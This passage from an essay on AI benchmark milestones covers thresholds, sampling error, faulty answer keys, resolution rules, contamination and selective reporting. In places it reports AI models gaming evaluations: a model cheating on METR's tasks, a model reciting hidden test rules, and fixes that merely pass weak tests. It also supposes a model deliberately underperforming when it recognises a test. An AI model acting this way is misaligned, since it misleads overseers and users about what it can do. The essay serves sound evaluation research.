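Marcus and Brundage saw some of these problems. They specified that the obituaries should match the length and quality of those in *The New York Times*, and proposed testing the last task on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all of them. They also limited the papers to proofs whose background results already exist in formal libraries, or that need only a little extra reading. This revision made the task fairer and easier to judge, but also easier to do.

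Other terms leave a lot to the judges, who must decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has attempted it. Modest cost could mean, for example, $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The allowance is sensible, because otherwise AI might fail a task only because no company had tried it. But ten weeks of an expert's time could cover much of the planning that the task was meant to test.

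Because the AI must do eight of the ten tasks, the last four matter more than they seem to. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as suited to ordinary adults, two as needing experts and four as at the limit of what the best people can do. An AI that did all of the first six would still need two of the last four. If one of those were the proofs, the other would have to be a great book, screenplay or discovery, where the standards are vaguest. So although the bet covers a broad range of abilities, its outcome could depend on whether a few judges like a novel.

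### Wording a project-completion test

The following checks would remove most of the problems above:

- Choose the work after the developers have finished the system, and let someone else choose it. Keep the choice within a stated field and period.
- List what the system receives: the brief, files, tools, time and money. If the target question is about replacing workers, leave the brief as incomplete as a real client would.
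- Name the judges and the exact question they must answer. "Would you accept this as finished?" and "Is this better than the expert's?" can give very different results.
- Hide the author from the judges where possible, and make sure they open and use the work instead of only looking at it.
- Count a project only if the judges accept all of it.
- Allow general instructions that apply to every project, but publish any help with a particular one and count that project as a failure.
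- Fix the number of attempts in advance and report all of them.
- Ask for several successes on different kinds of work, and ignore any whose appeal depends on a machine having done it.
- For discoveries, record what people already knew and what they told the system, so that a later dispute about credit has something to go on.

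## Setting the threshold and the rule for deciding it was met

An exam is easier to judge than a finished project because a program marks it and personal taste doesn't affect the score. Someone still has to set the passing score, and two people can look at the same model's results and disagree about whether it passed.

A useful threshold lies between the guessing floor, which is the score expected from random guessing, and the *score ceiling*, which is the highest score expected from a fully competent system when some questions or answer keys are faulty. On GPQA Diamond the floor is 25%. A model can score lower, but usually for a trivial reason. Epoch AI measured 13% to 15% for three models that often failed to give their answers in the required format. The ceiling is harder to determine, and every score between the two is partly due to chance.

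### How exact a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The score on the draw is then an estimate of the score on the pool. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions, the typical size of the error is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 90% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 4.2 points, so it runs from about 86% to 94%.

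Detecting small differences therefore takes many more questions. An interval that separates 90% from 88% can extend no more than two points each way, which requires (1.96/0.02)² × 0.09, or roughly 860 questions. Even with that many, a model whose true rate is 90% will score a little under 90% about half the time, and its interval will then include 88%. An 80% chance of telling the two rates apart requires about 2,000 questions, and the whole GPQA collection has only 448.

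Comparing two models takes more questions, because both scores contain error. If we treat scores of 90% and 88% as independent, the minimum rises from 860 questions to about 1,880. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 940 questions are enough.

Running the test again reduces only part of the error. A model might always get 167 of the 198 questions right, always miss 11, and have an even chance on each of the other 20. It would average 177 correct answers, or 89.4%, just below a 90% threshold, but would have a 25% chance of getting the required 179 in a single run. That chance rises to 77% if its developer runs the test five times and publishes the best result, and falls below 2% if an evaluator averages 16 runs.

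Averaging runs removes most of the luck in the model's answers, but none of the luck in the choice of questions. In this example, averaging 16 runs shrinks the interval only from ±4.3 points to ±3.7. The remaining uncertainty doesn't matter for a bet about these 198 questions, but it does for a claim about graduate-level science questions in general, and only more questions will reduce it.

Published error bars may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% below the true ones. The problem may be smaller for GPQA than for most evaluations, since grading multiple-choice answers adds no error, but 4.2 points is best read as a lower limit.

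### Where the ceiling is

Suppose a share *f* of GPQA's questions is unusable, and a competent system can only guess the keyed answers on those questions. Its expected score is then (1 − *f*) + *f*/4, or 1 − 0.75*f*. The table shows what this means for a 90% threshold.

| Unusable questions | Score ceiling | Accuracy on the sound questions needed to score 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
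| 3.5% | 97% | 92% |
| 5% | 96% | 93% |
| 8% | 94% | 96% |

The 3.5% row comes from the most direct check of GPQA's answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had 20 specialists, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, review worked solutions to the 198 Diamond questions. They disagreed with the question writers on seven, and one of the original GPQA checkers had also expressed doubt about several of those. The true number could be higher, because accepting a plausible worked solution is easier than reaching the same answer unaided.

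*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered as statistically suspicious. Weaker models answered these six almost at random, while stronger models agreed on the same option, which the answer key marks wrong. Either an error in the key or a well-designed trap would produce this pattern, and the paper treats GPQA's keys as correct.

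If 8% of the questions were unusable, the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra would be above the ceiling. Luck is unlikely to explain this score. With 16 unusable questions, the model would have had to answer every sound question correctly and guess nine of the 16 correctly, when the expected number is four. The probability of this in a single run is below 1%. The same model also scored 96.1% at another setting, and four other models in Vals AI's table scored above 94%.

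More likely, fewer than 8% of GPQA's questions are unusable. If models can only guess on the unusable questions, a true rate of 96.3% implies that these make up at most about 5% of the total, which fits the seven that Recchia and colleagues found.

Models may also do better than guessing on faulty questions, perhaps because they saw the answer key in training or can work out what the question's writer meant. A misprint in a formula, for example, can leave the intended answer obvious. But if the key is wrong and the right answer is among the other options, a competent model loses the mark every time. An evaluator could learn more by looking at a model's answers to the seven doubtful questions. If the model reliably picks wrong answers because they are in the key, it has learned about the test, and its score overstates its knowledge of science.

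### The FrontierMath audit

An early estimate of the fault rate can be much too low. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and expert mathematicians reviewed every one before release. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts the original estimate at 7% of problems and reports that, at the time of writing, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

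In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

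Guessing earns almost nothing on FrontierMath, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. So if a third of the original problems had fatal errors, the highest achievable score was about 67%, not the 93% implied by the first estimate. In October 2025, Epoch AI had projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Someone who bet that a model would reach 80% could have lost no matter how good the models became. Some problems that looked too hard for AI in 2025 probably also simply had errors.

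Specialists have scrutinized GPQA's answer key more than most. With any new benchmark, a forecaster should still set the threshold well below the maximum score its creators expect, and say in advance how to judge the milestone if they correct the questions.

### What a human baseline measures

Many thresholds are set relative to a human score, which depends on test conditions as much as a model's score does. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. Without these details, a low score from a hurried or poorly equipped group could make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's GPQA baseline would not meet this standard.

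The baseline for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the visual puzzles, is much better documented. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of the public worked at computers in a conference room and earned $115–150 a session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

| | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test | Experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI | Members of the public |
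| Number of people | Not stated | 407 |
| Time allowed | Not stated | 90 minutes a session |
| How people's results affected selection | Questions stayed if the original expert checkers got them right | Puzzles stayed if at least two people solved at least part of them |
| Human score | About 70% | 66% of attempts, or 75% averaged by puzzle |

Selection matters most when the people who set the baseline also decided which questions to keep, so GPQA's original checkers can't serve as a baseline for Diamond. The ARC-AGI-2 figures have the same flaw, because they come from the sessions that decided which puzzles stayed. The effect there seems modest, since people solved 62% of all candidate puzzles they attempted and 66% of those that were kept. At least two people had to solve a puzzle, so it could stay even if eight out of ten failed it. But if only two people tried a puzzle, both had to succeed,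 which is probably one reason the average by puzzle is higher.

Chollet and colleagues also say that people solved 100% of the puzzles. This is true of the panel as a whole, because at least two people solved each puzzle, but few individuals would come close. A model that scored 70% would be above the average across attempts, below the average across puzzles, and far below 100%. Anyone who sets "human level" as a threshold has to choose one of these three figures.

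The choice matters even more for ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, where the score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says humans can solve all the games. The foundation tested about 500 people and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up didn't count. OpenAI estimated from the official logs of the public games that the average tester would score only 48%.

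Human scores have sampling error too. Suppose OpenAI's experts gave one answer to each Diamond question. Their score of 69.7% would have a margin of error of about 6.4 points, even ignoring differences between experts. o1's 77.3% would then not be clearly better, because the 7.6-point difference would have a margin of error of nearly nine points. A threshold well above the human score, such as 90%, avoids this problem.

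### Choosing the line

The threshold should also be far enough below the ceiling that a very good system will cross it. On GPQA, a cautious forecaster might take 94% as the lowest plausible ceiling and subtract four points for sampling error, which gives 90%. People probably chose 90% because it is a round number, but it is also about as high as the threshold could sensibly go. A 95% threshold might have mostly tested the quality of the answer key.

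How to allow for sampling error depends on the purpose. In a bet, the simplest rule is to ignore it and let the reported score decide, since luck affects both sides equally. Someone who wants to show that a model's true rate is at least 90% needs a measured score of about 93.5%, so that the whole confidence interval is above 90%. Gemini 3 Pro's 91.7% did not meet that standard, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did with the 95.45% that Vals AI measured. A developer who must add safeguards before a model's true rate reaches 90% should act when the measured score reaches about 85%, because the interval then already includes 90%.

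### What each condition is worth

Two people who agree on the benchmark and the threshold can still disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. A *resolution rule* is the set of written conditions for deciding this, and the scores below show how much the result depends on it.

| Condition | Model and benchmark | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 62.7% (Standard) | 98.6% (Provider Adapter) |
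| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 17.5% (low) | 62.7% (maximum) |
| Attempts | GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 29% (one run) | 46% (solved at least once in 32 runs) |
| Token limit | GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 25% (usual limit) | 29% (ten times the limit) |
| Evaluator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond | 55% (Epoch AI) | 65% (Anthropic) |

The harness can make an even bigger difference than the table shows. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. Its best result was 99.9%, at high effort. OpenAI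 used that figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, to claim that the model had saturated the benchmark.

OpenAI had argued for such a harness five weeks earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Bigio and Sanders point out that ChatGPT uses the same settings as the corrected setup, so the higher score better reflects the performance customers get.

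ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both harnesses are reasonable. The adapter is better for measuring what a product can do, and the Standard harness is better for finding which developer's model performs best with the same minimal help. The mistake is to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7%.

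A spending limit can also decide the result, because it can in effect determine which harness is allowed. GPT-6 Astra's runs on the Standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000, and the run at maximum effort was the cheapest. With the adapter, runs cost between $17,000 and $24,000. A limit of $20,000 would have excluded every Standard run and allowed four of the six adapter runs.

Scores on FrontierMath depend on how many attempts are counted. In October 2025, the best score in a single run was 29%. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and 57% had been solved at least once by at least one model. The single-run score is the right figure for someone who wants to use a model on such problems, while the 57% is more useful as a hint of what later models might do reliably. Counting a question as solved if any run gets it right would be meaningless on GPQA, a multiple-choice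 test, because 32 rounds of blind guessing would hit the right answer at least once on 99.99% of the questions.

Tools and token limits mattered less in that study, but enough to decide a close bet. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. GPT-5 gained four points when Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so at least one of those points was probably luck. Epoch AI's current instructions for FrontierMath are a good example of how to specify such conditions. They allow the model up to a million tokens, require an answer after 660,000, and list the exact versions of the software it may use.

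### Who runs the test

Developers' own GPQA scores are usually close to independent ones. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight models, they averaged only 0.7 points higher. But because of sampling error, the comparison could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about four to six points for any one model, and it included only one model from each developer.

A developer's reported score sometimes differs from an independent measurement. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but couldn't identify them because developers often don't publish their prompts. On FrontierMath, according to a comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI announced one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25% for o3-mini. Epoch AI measured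 11%, and doubted that the public could get the higher score from the model.

Published scores can also change. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after launch. The FrontierMath score it listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Developers may have good reasons for such corrections, but anyone betting on the result should save a copy of the page and agree on which day's score counts.

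Using an independent evaluator still leaves some problems. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models, so a bet that relied on it alone could no longer resolve. Evaluators also run the test differently. The sample prompt in Inspect Evals' documentation tells the model to reply with only a letter, which may partly explain GPT-5.1's low score there. Epoch AI's version, which tadamcz published as *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, asks the model to think step by step before answering, shuffles the four options, and repeats each question 16 times.

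### A complete rule

The sample bet below, which two people might have agreed to in January 2025, sets the threshold at 90% on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3 Pro would probably have reached that score in November 2025. A bet made now would need a harder benchmark and new dates, but it could use the same clauses.

1. Claim: an AI model released by 31 December 2025 scores at least 90% on GPQA Diamond.
2. Questions: the test uses the 198 questions and the answer key as they stand on the day both parties sign. Later corrections don't affect the result.
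3. Model: any paying customer can use the model on the day of the test. Public previews count, but internal versions and combinations of several models do not.
4. Harness: the evaluator uses Epoch AI's public GPQA code without changes to the prompt, at the highest reasoning effort that the developer sells.
5. Tools: the model has no web search, no code execution and no access to files.
6. Attempts: the model answers each question 16 times, and the score is the average over all 3,168 answers. Nobody may take a majority vote or select the best run. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.
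7. Spending: the whole test costs no more than $2,000 at the developer's list prices.
8. Evaluator: Epoch AI's result decides. If Epoch AI publishes none within 60 days of the model's release, the parties pay a named third person to run the same code. The developer's own score never counts.
9. Close results: the average decides, without rounding and without any allowance for sampling error, so 89.96% is a failure.
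10. Cheating: if the evaluator finds that the model obtained an answer from outside the question, that answer counts as wrong, as in METR's usual rule. A suspicion that the model saw the questions in training doesn't change the score.
11. Deadline: the evaluator must publish by 31 March 2026. The parties save a copy of the result that day, and later edits count only if the evaluator announces an error within 30 days.
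12. Disputes: if these clauses don't settle the matter, a referee whom both parties named at the start decides within two weeks. If no test under these conditions is possible, the bet is void.

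## Guarding against leaked questions, training to the test and cheating

Clause 10 of the sample bet ignores any suspicion that a model saw the questions in training. That keeps the bet simple, since outsiders can rarely prove such a thing, but it means a model could reach 90% without the ability that GPQA is supposed to measure. A score can rise in this way for four reasons:

- Contamination: the model's training data contain test questions or answers, so it can recall an answer instead of working it out.
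- Training to the test: the developer trains the model on material that resembles the benchmark in format or topic, without using the questions themselves.
- Selective reporting: the developer tests many variants of a model, or runs one model many times, and publishes only the best score.
- Cheating: the system satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

Not all of this is dishonest. Questions can leak into training data by accident, and a developer may train a model on chemistry problems because its customers want help with chemistry.

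### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this happens, and each has a counterpart in AI benchmarks:

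- Regressional: the score is an imperfect proxy, so anyone who picks the highest scorer also tends to pick a lucky one.
- Extremal: the score tracks ability over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Near the top of GPQA, for example, differences between models may depend more on faulty answer keys than on science.
- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the ability, like a teacher who changes pupils' marks.
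- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the measure. The standard example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The regressional effect occurs even if everyone is honest. Suppose 20 models take an exam. Their true abilities average 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, which is about right for 198 questions. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. The highest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will average about 89.3%. But ability accounts for only 16/25, or 64%, of the variance in scores, so the top scorer's true ability is on average only 64% of the way from 80% to 89.3%. That is about 86%, more than three points below its score.

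*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest type to deal with, because a statistician who knows how much of the variation is luck can correct for it, as we just did. The extremal type is harder to anticipate, since the relationship may change abruptly outside the observed range. Causal and adversarial effects are hard to correct because outsiders usually don't know what the developer did.

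### Leaked and reworded questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways benchmark questions get into training data. Developers may collect a benchmark's files from the web, along with blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Collections of practice questions used in later training may also include benchmark questions, and a few developers may add them on purpose.

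A direct way to look for leaks is to see whether a model can write out test questions that are not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four public base models, which have not had the further training that turns models into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, and in one case reproduced a typing error in the original. A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the correct answer.

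Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set, or about 155 of its 448 questions, while the other three models reproduced none. The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong, which cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last among the four. This adjustment is probably too harsh, because ERNIE could presumably have answered some of those questions anyway. A model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the questions. The study tested none of the commercial models that set GPQA records, so it can't show whether leaks helped them.

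*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores need not change the order of models. That helps someone choosing between two models, but not someone who has bet on a fixed threshold. If leaks raise every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same, but models reach the threshold early.

Developers usually filter their training data by removing text that shares long strings of words or characters with a test question. This misses rewritten questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these in the published training data of Olmo 3. They found at least one rewritten version of every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of programming-contest problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the rewritten copies.

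They also measured how much such copies help. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, the test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had not trained on. It didn't rise on a related test of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing there. When the researchers mixed in reworded questions at roughly the rate they occur naturally, about four in every 10,000 training items, scores on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

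Training on some of a benchmark's questions can improve a model's answers to the others, so an evaluator can't correct for contamination just by deleting the leaked questions. This also makes contamination harder to distinguish from training to the test. In both cases the model gets better at the kind of question on the benchmark, but may not improve at anything else.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

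SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model is given a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and it passes if its solution passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow rise was due to the models or the problems.

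OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too strict. One required the new code to contain a function whose name the description never mentioned. Others tested for features that the description left out.

OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible and the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best score achieved.

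The audit also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce from memory. All three produced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems.

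Strict tests lower scores by failing models that solve the problem in a different way from the original fix. Memorization raises scores, and it helps more when tests are strict, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the details they check. A higher score on SWE-bench Verified might therefore have reflected either better programming or more memorization.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after its own checks found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers flagged 34.1%.

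Some of these faults raise scores. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers thought the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A model can benefit from this without intending to, by stopping once its fix would pass the tests, even if the fix wouldn't satisfy the user. The engineers considered another 25% or so of the benchmark broken in other ways. If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 75%. Some models did, so they must have passed some of those tasks by guessing or remembering the unstated requirements.

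### Publishing the best of many variants

Selective reporting can inflate scores even when no questions have leaked. Suppose the 20 models in the earlier example were variants of a single model, each with a true ability of 80%. The best of them would still score about 85.6%, with the gain due entirely to luck.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents, as in chess. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points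 higher than a single entry.

The researchers also submitted models to the leaderboard themselves. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

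Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It also pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimated that a company that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as people cast new votes on the released model. It said any provider could test several variants, and promised to mark some ratings as provisional until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

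Arena is right that the gain from luck shrinks as votes accumulate. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 21 points too high by luck alone. Arena's estimate of 11 points for 50 variants implies scores about twice as precise, so the two sides' figures contradict each other less than they seem to.

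But fresh votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. A variant that is better at pleasing voters will keep its advantage, even if it is no better at anything else. Arena sees this as a benefit, because it helps companies find their best models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, replied that companies able to test dozens of models and hide the losing scores have a strong incentive to game the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many such variants a company can test at once. Publishing every score would let readers make the correction themselves.

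Private testing also gives companies more of the leaderboard's questions to train on. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that an AI judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. It is still a good example of training to the test, because the model improved little on other tasks.

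### What a fall on fresh questions shows

If a model has memorised a benchmark, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They took care to make the two sets equally hard. People could barely tell the new problems from the old and solved about four of either kind in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

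Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the models most likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to drop the most. The leading models' scores hardly fell. Even the models that dropped could still do arithmetic. For example, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower but solved over half of the new problems. A lower score on fresh questions therefore means that the old score was too high, but it doesn't mean that the model lacks the ability.

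Writing new problems by hand is slow. Srivastava and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues describe, instead turned problems from the MATH benchmark into small programs that produce the same problem with different numbers each time. The programs can produce unlimited variants, and the results also suggested that models had memorised parts of the benchmark. But a model that has learned the method for one variant can solve all the others, so the variants test less than new problems would.

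Later studies found larger falls:

| Model | Familiar tasks | Score | Fresh or changed tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Java tasks from before its training cutoff | 52.0% | Java tasks from after the cutoff | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | Scala tasks from before the cutoff | 35.8% | Scala tasks from after the cutoff | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89 software tasks | 75.8% | The same tasks with altered requirements or starting code | 62.5% |
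| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 89 software tasks | 83.8% | The same tasks with altered requirements or starting code | 68.0% |

The GPT-4o results come from *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), and the others from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which repeated an experiment by Lo and Lo. Scores may instead have fallen because the new tasks were harder. GPT-4o's scores in two less common languages, OCaml and Haskell, stayed steady over the same period, which is some evidence against this, but those scores were already low and had less room to fall. The altered software tasks are harder to judge, because a changed requirement may make a task more difficult even for someone who never saw the original. Part of the 13- and 16-point falls may therefore have nothing to do with memory.

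A model can also do worse on new questions because its knowledge is out of date. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their training data ended, but a doctor who had stopped keeping up with medicine at the same time might have done worse too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording questions can raise a model's score as well as lower it, so some models are just sensitive to wording. A drop in score is stronger evidence of gaming if other models of similar ability don't show it.

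A gain on one benchmark alone is another warning sign, and the Epoch Capabilities Index can help check for it. The rough GPQA curve from earlier correctly predicted a score of about 84% for o3. A score of 95% would have needed an explanation, though it might have been an innocent one, such as OpenAI focusing on science as Anthropic has on coding. Testing the model on new chemistry questions in a different format would help show whether it had improved at chemistry or only at GPQA.

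Scores can also be too low. A model may recognise that someone is testing it and deliberately do worse than it could, for instance if good results would lead its developer to restrict it. This matters a great deal for a safety threshold, where people take a low score as reassurance, but hardly at all for a bet on GPQA, where developers want high scores. Fresh questions won't reveal the problem, because a model can hold back on old and new questions alike.

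### What each safeguard catches

No single safeguard deals with all four problems:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Memorised answers from public copies | Training on similar questions; faults that outsiders can't see |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Memorised answers, including from private leaks | Old problems in a new form; training to the format |
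| Paraphrased copies | Memory of exact wording | Memory of the solution itself |
| Independent runs | Lucky runs and unusual settings | Leaks, faulty tests and a choice among unreleased variants |
| Reading transcripts | Cheating, and knowledge of unstated requirements | Anything the model doesn't write down |

Test questions are difficult to keep private because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's computers to test a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues sent the GSM1k questions this way and trusted companies not to train on them, but held back a few extra problems in case of a leak. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricted questions can also spread indirectly, for example when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. Even if the questions stay private, other researchers can't reproduce the test. *M-GATE*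 (2026), a test of language skills, accepts this drawback and publishes only sample questions. Anyone who uses a private test should make sure that someone outside the organisation has checked the answers.

It can be hard to tell whether questions were written after a model's cutoff, because developers don't always disclose the date. When they didn't, *LiveMedBench* used the model's release date instead. The questions also have to be new in substance, because a physics problem written yesterday may need the same steps as one that has been in textbooks for decades.

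An independent run can confirm a score even when the benchmark is flawed. The Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, but OpenAI still concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test, can reveal problems that the score doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is one example. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives another from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. While working, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, and some of the rules might have been good guesses, though guessing is a less likely explanation for nine tasks than for one. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for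 writing a choral harmony. Its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests would check. The task had never mentioned them, but many textbooks contain similar ranges. Transcripts are less useful for GPQA, where a model that remembers an answer can write a plausible derivation for it. Many developers also don't show the model's full reasoning.

The most useful addition to a bet like the one on GPQA would be a second set of unpublished questions, written by similar experts after the model's release. If each set has 198 questions and the model's true accuracy is 90% on both, chance alone can easily make the two scores differ by up to six points. Even an unlimited supply of new questions would reduce that margin only to about four points, because Diamond is so small. A reasonable clause would cancel the bet if the model scored more than six points lower on the new set, provided that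 experts found the two sets equally hard.

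## Telling when a milestone is used up, and replacing it

A benchmark can stop being useful without leaked questions or cheating, simply because all the leading models do well on it. Vals AI's archived table of GPQA Diamond scores, last updated in September 2026, lists 26 models with scores of at least 90%. A score that high was news in November 2025, but it no longer helps tell the top models apart.

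### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the best models' scores are too close to separate the models reliably and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. It calls a benchmark *stagnated* when the scores are that close but not near the ceiling. Its example of stagnation is LiveBench, whose creators regularly update its questions. The top five models were about one point apart but scored only around 79%. A better kind of model might end a plateau like that.

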